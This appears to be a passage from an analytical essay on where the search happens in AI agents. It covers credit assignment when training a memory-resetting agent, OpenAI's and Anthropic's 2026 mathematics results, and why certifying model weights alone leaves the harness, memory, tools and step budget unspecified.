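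Training determined whether the agent used its memory tool at all. Ma and colleagues first trained it on examples from a stronger model, which brought it to 60.4% on the same questions. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. Each context reset starts a new segment of the run, and the obvious method gives every segment the same credit. If the agent spends two segments investigating the wrong person, clears its context and finds the right one in the third, this method rewards the two wasted segments as much as the third.

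With this method, the agent made its first reset later and later until it had almost stopped using the reset tool, and accuracy fell to 51.7%. Giving each run the same total weight, however many segments it had, raised accuracy only to 57.8%. Ma and colleagues got 65.2% by training on only the last segment of each run. Each segment has to end with an answer or a reset, because a run that overflows its context fails. The agent can therefore learn from last segments alone to clear its context before it runs out of space.

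All these versions had the same architecture and tools, but one relied on its memory and another hardly used it. An inspector would have to watch an agent run to tell which kind it was.

### Single prompts and teams of agents in mathematics

OpenAI and Anthropic organised their AI work on hard mathematics differently in 2026. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with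 Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

Even a single prompt leads to thousands of forward passes. The number of prompts does show that, for most problems, no person suggested another approach between attempts. The iteration happened after the prompt, somewhere in the model's reasoning and whatever software OpenAI ran around it. We can't tell from this number whether the model tried ideas one after another in a long trace, worked with tools or made many attempts in parallel.

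The 372 problems are about 9% of those the model received, so a person or a program also had to separate the successes from the rest at the end. This selection does not make the proofs less valid, but it matters for judging how reliably the system finds proofs.

OpenAI disclosed a little more about the process behind its earlier set of ten proofs, released in August 2026 and described by Willison. An internal version of Astra solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. OpenAI published formal versions of the results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, along with an account of how each proof came together, which a language model wrote from the reasoning traces. OpenAI has not published the traces, the prompts or the number of problems that the model failed to solve.

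The account helps explain the ideas, but it is weak evidence about the search. Writers who reconstruct a discovery tend to leave out dead ends, and outsiders cannot check the account against the original search. The Lean code has a similar limitation because it establishes whether a theorem is true but does not show how many failed attempts came before the proof.

Andrew Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had to express a very long argument in a form that a computer could check, rather than discover a proof. A proof checker can reject a faulty step and report where it failed, which gives agents an evaluation that does not depend on their own judgement. Some of the iteration must also have happened between agents, since dozens of them worked on one proof, and the researcher in charge could redirect them. No single agent's trace could contain most of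 this search, whereas one complete trace might do so for one of OpenAI's October problems.

### What the weights leave open

Case reports from deployed agents are good evidence of what a whole system can achieve, but they seldom show where in the system the search happened. The work behind a score or a finished proof could have been divided in many ways between forward passes, notes, tools and people.

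A harness makes better experiments fairly easy, because the agent's notes and memories are text that experimenters can edit. As with a reasoning trace, they could mark a promising option as failed in one of Traverse's memories and see whether the agent abandons it. Ma and colleagues changed when the agent clears its context, but did not report a test of this kind. Only the developer could run such a test on private reasoning.

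A certificate that names only a set of weights leaves four things unstated:

- The harness determines what each pass gets to read.
- The memory determines how long a rejected option stays rejected, and whether it can carry over from one session to the next.
- The tools determine what can run outside the network, including programs that the agent has yet to write.
- The step budget determines how many candidates the agent can get through. Traverse allows up to 512 turns, and its harness tells the agent after every tool call how many remain, so the budget also affects when the agent decides to stop.

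An operator can change any of these in an afternoon without retraining the model. A certificate for GPT-5.6 Sol's weights, for example, would have stayed the same when OpenAI changed two settings and nearly tripled the model's score. A certificate for the deployed system would have to specify all four and lapse when any of them changed. Even then, it could establish little about an agent that writes its own tools, unless the operator restricted what those tools could do.
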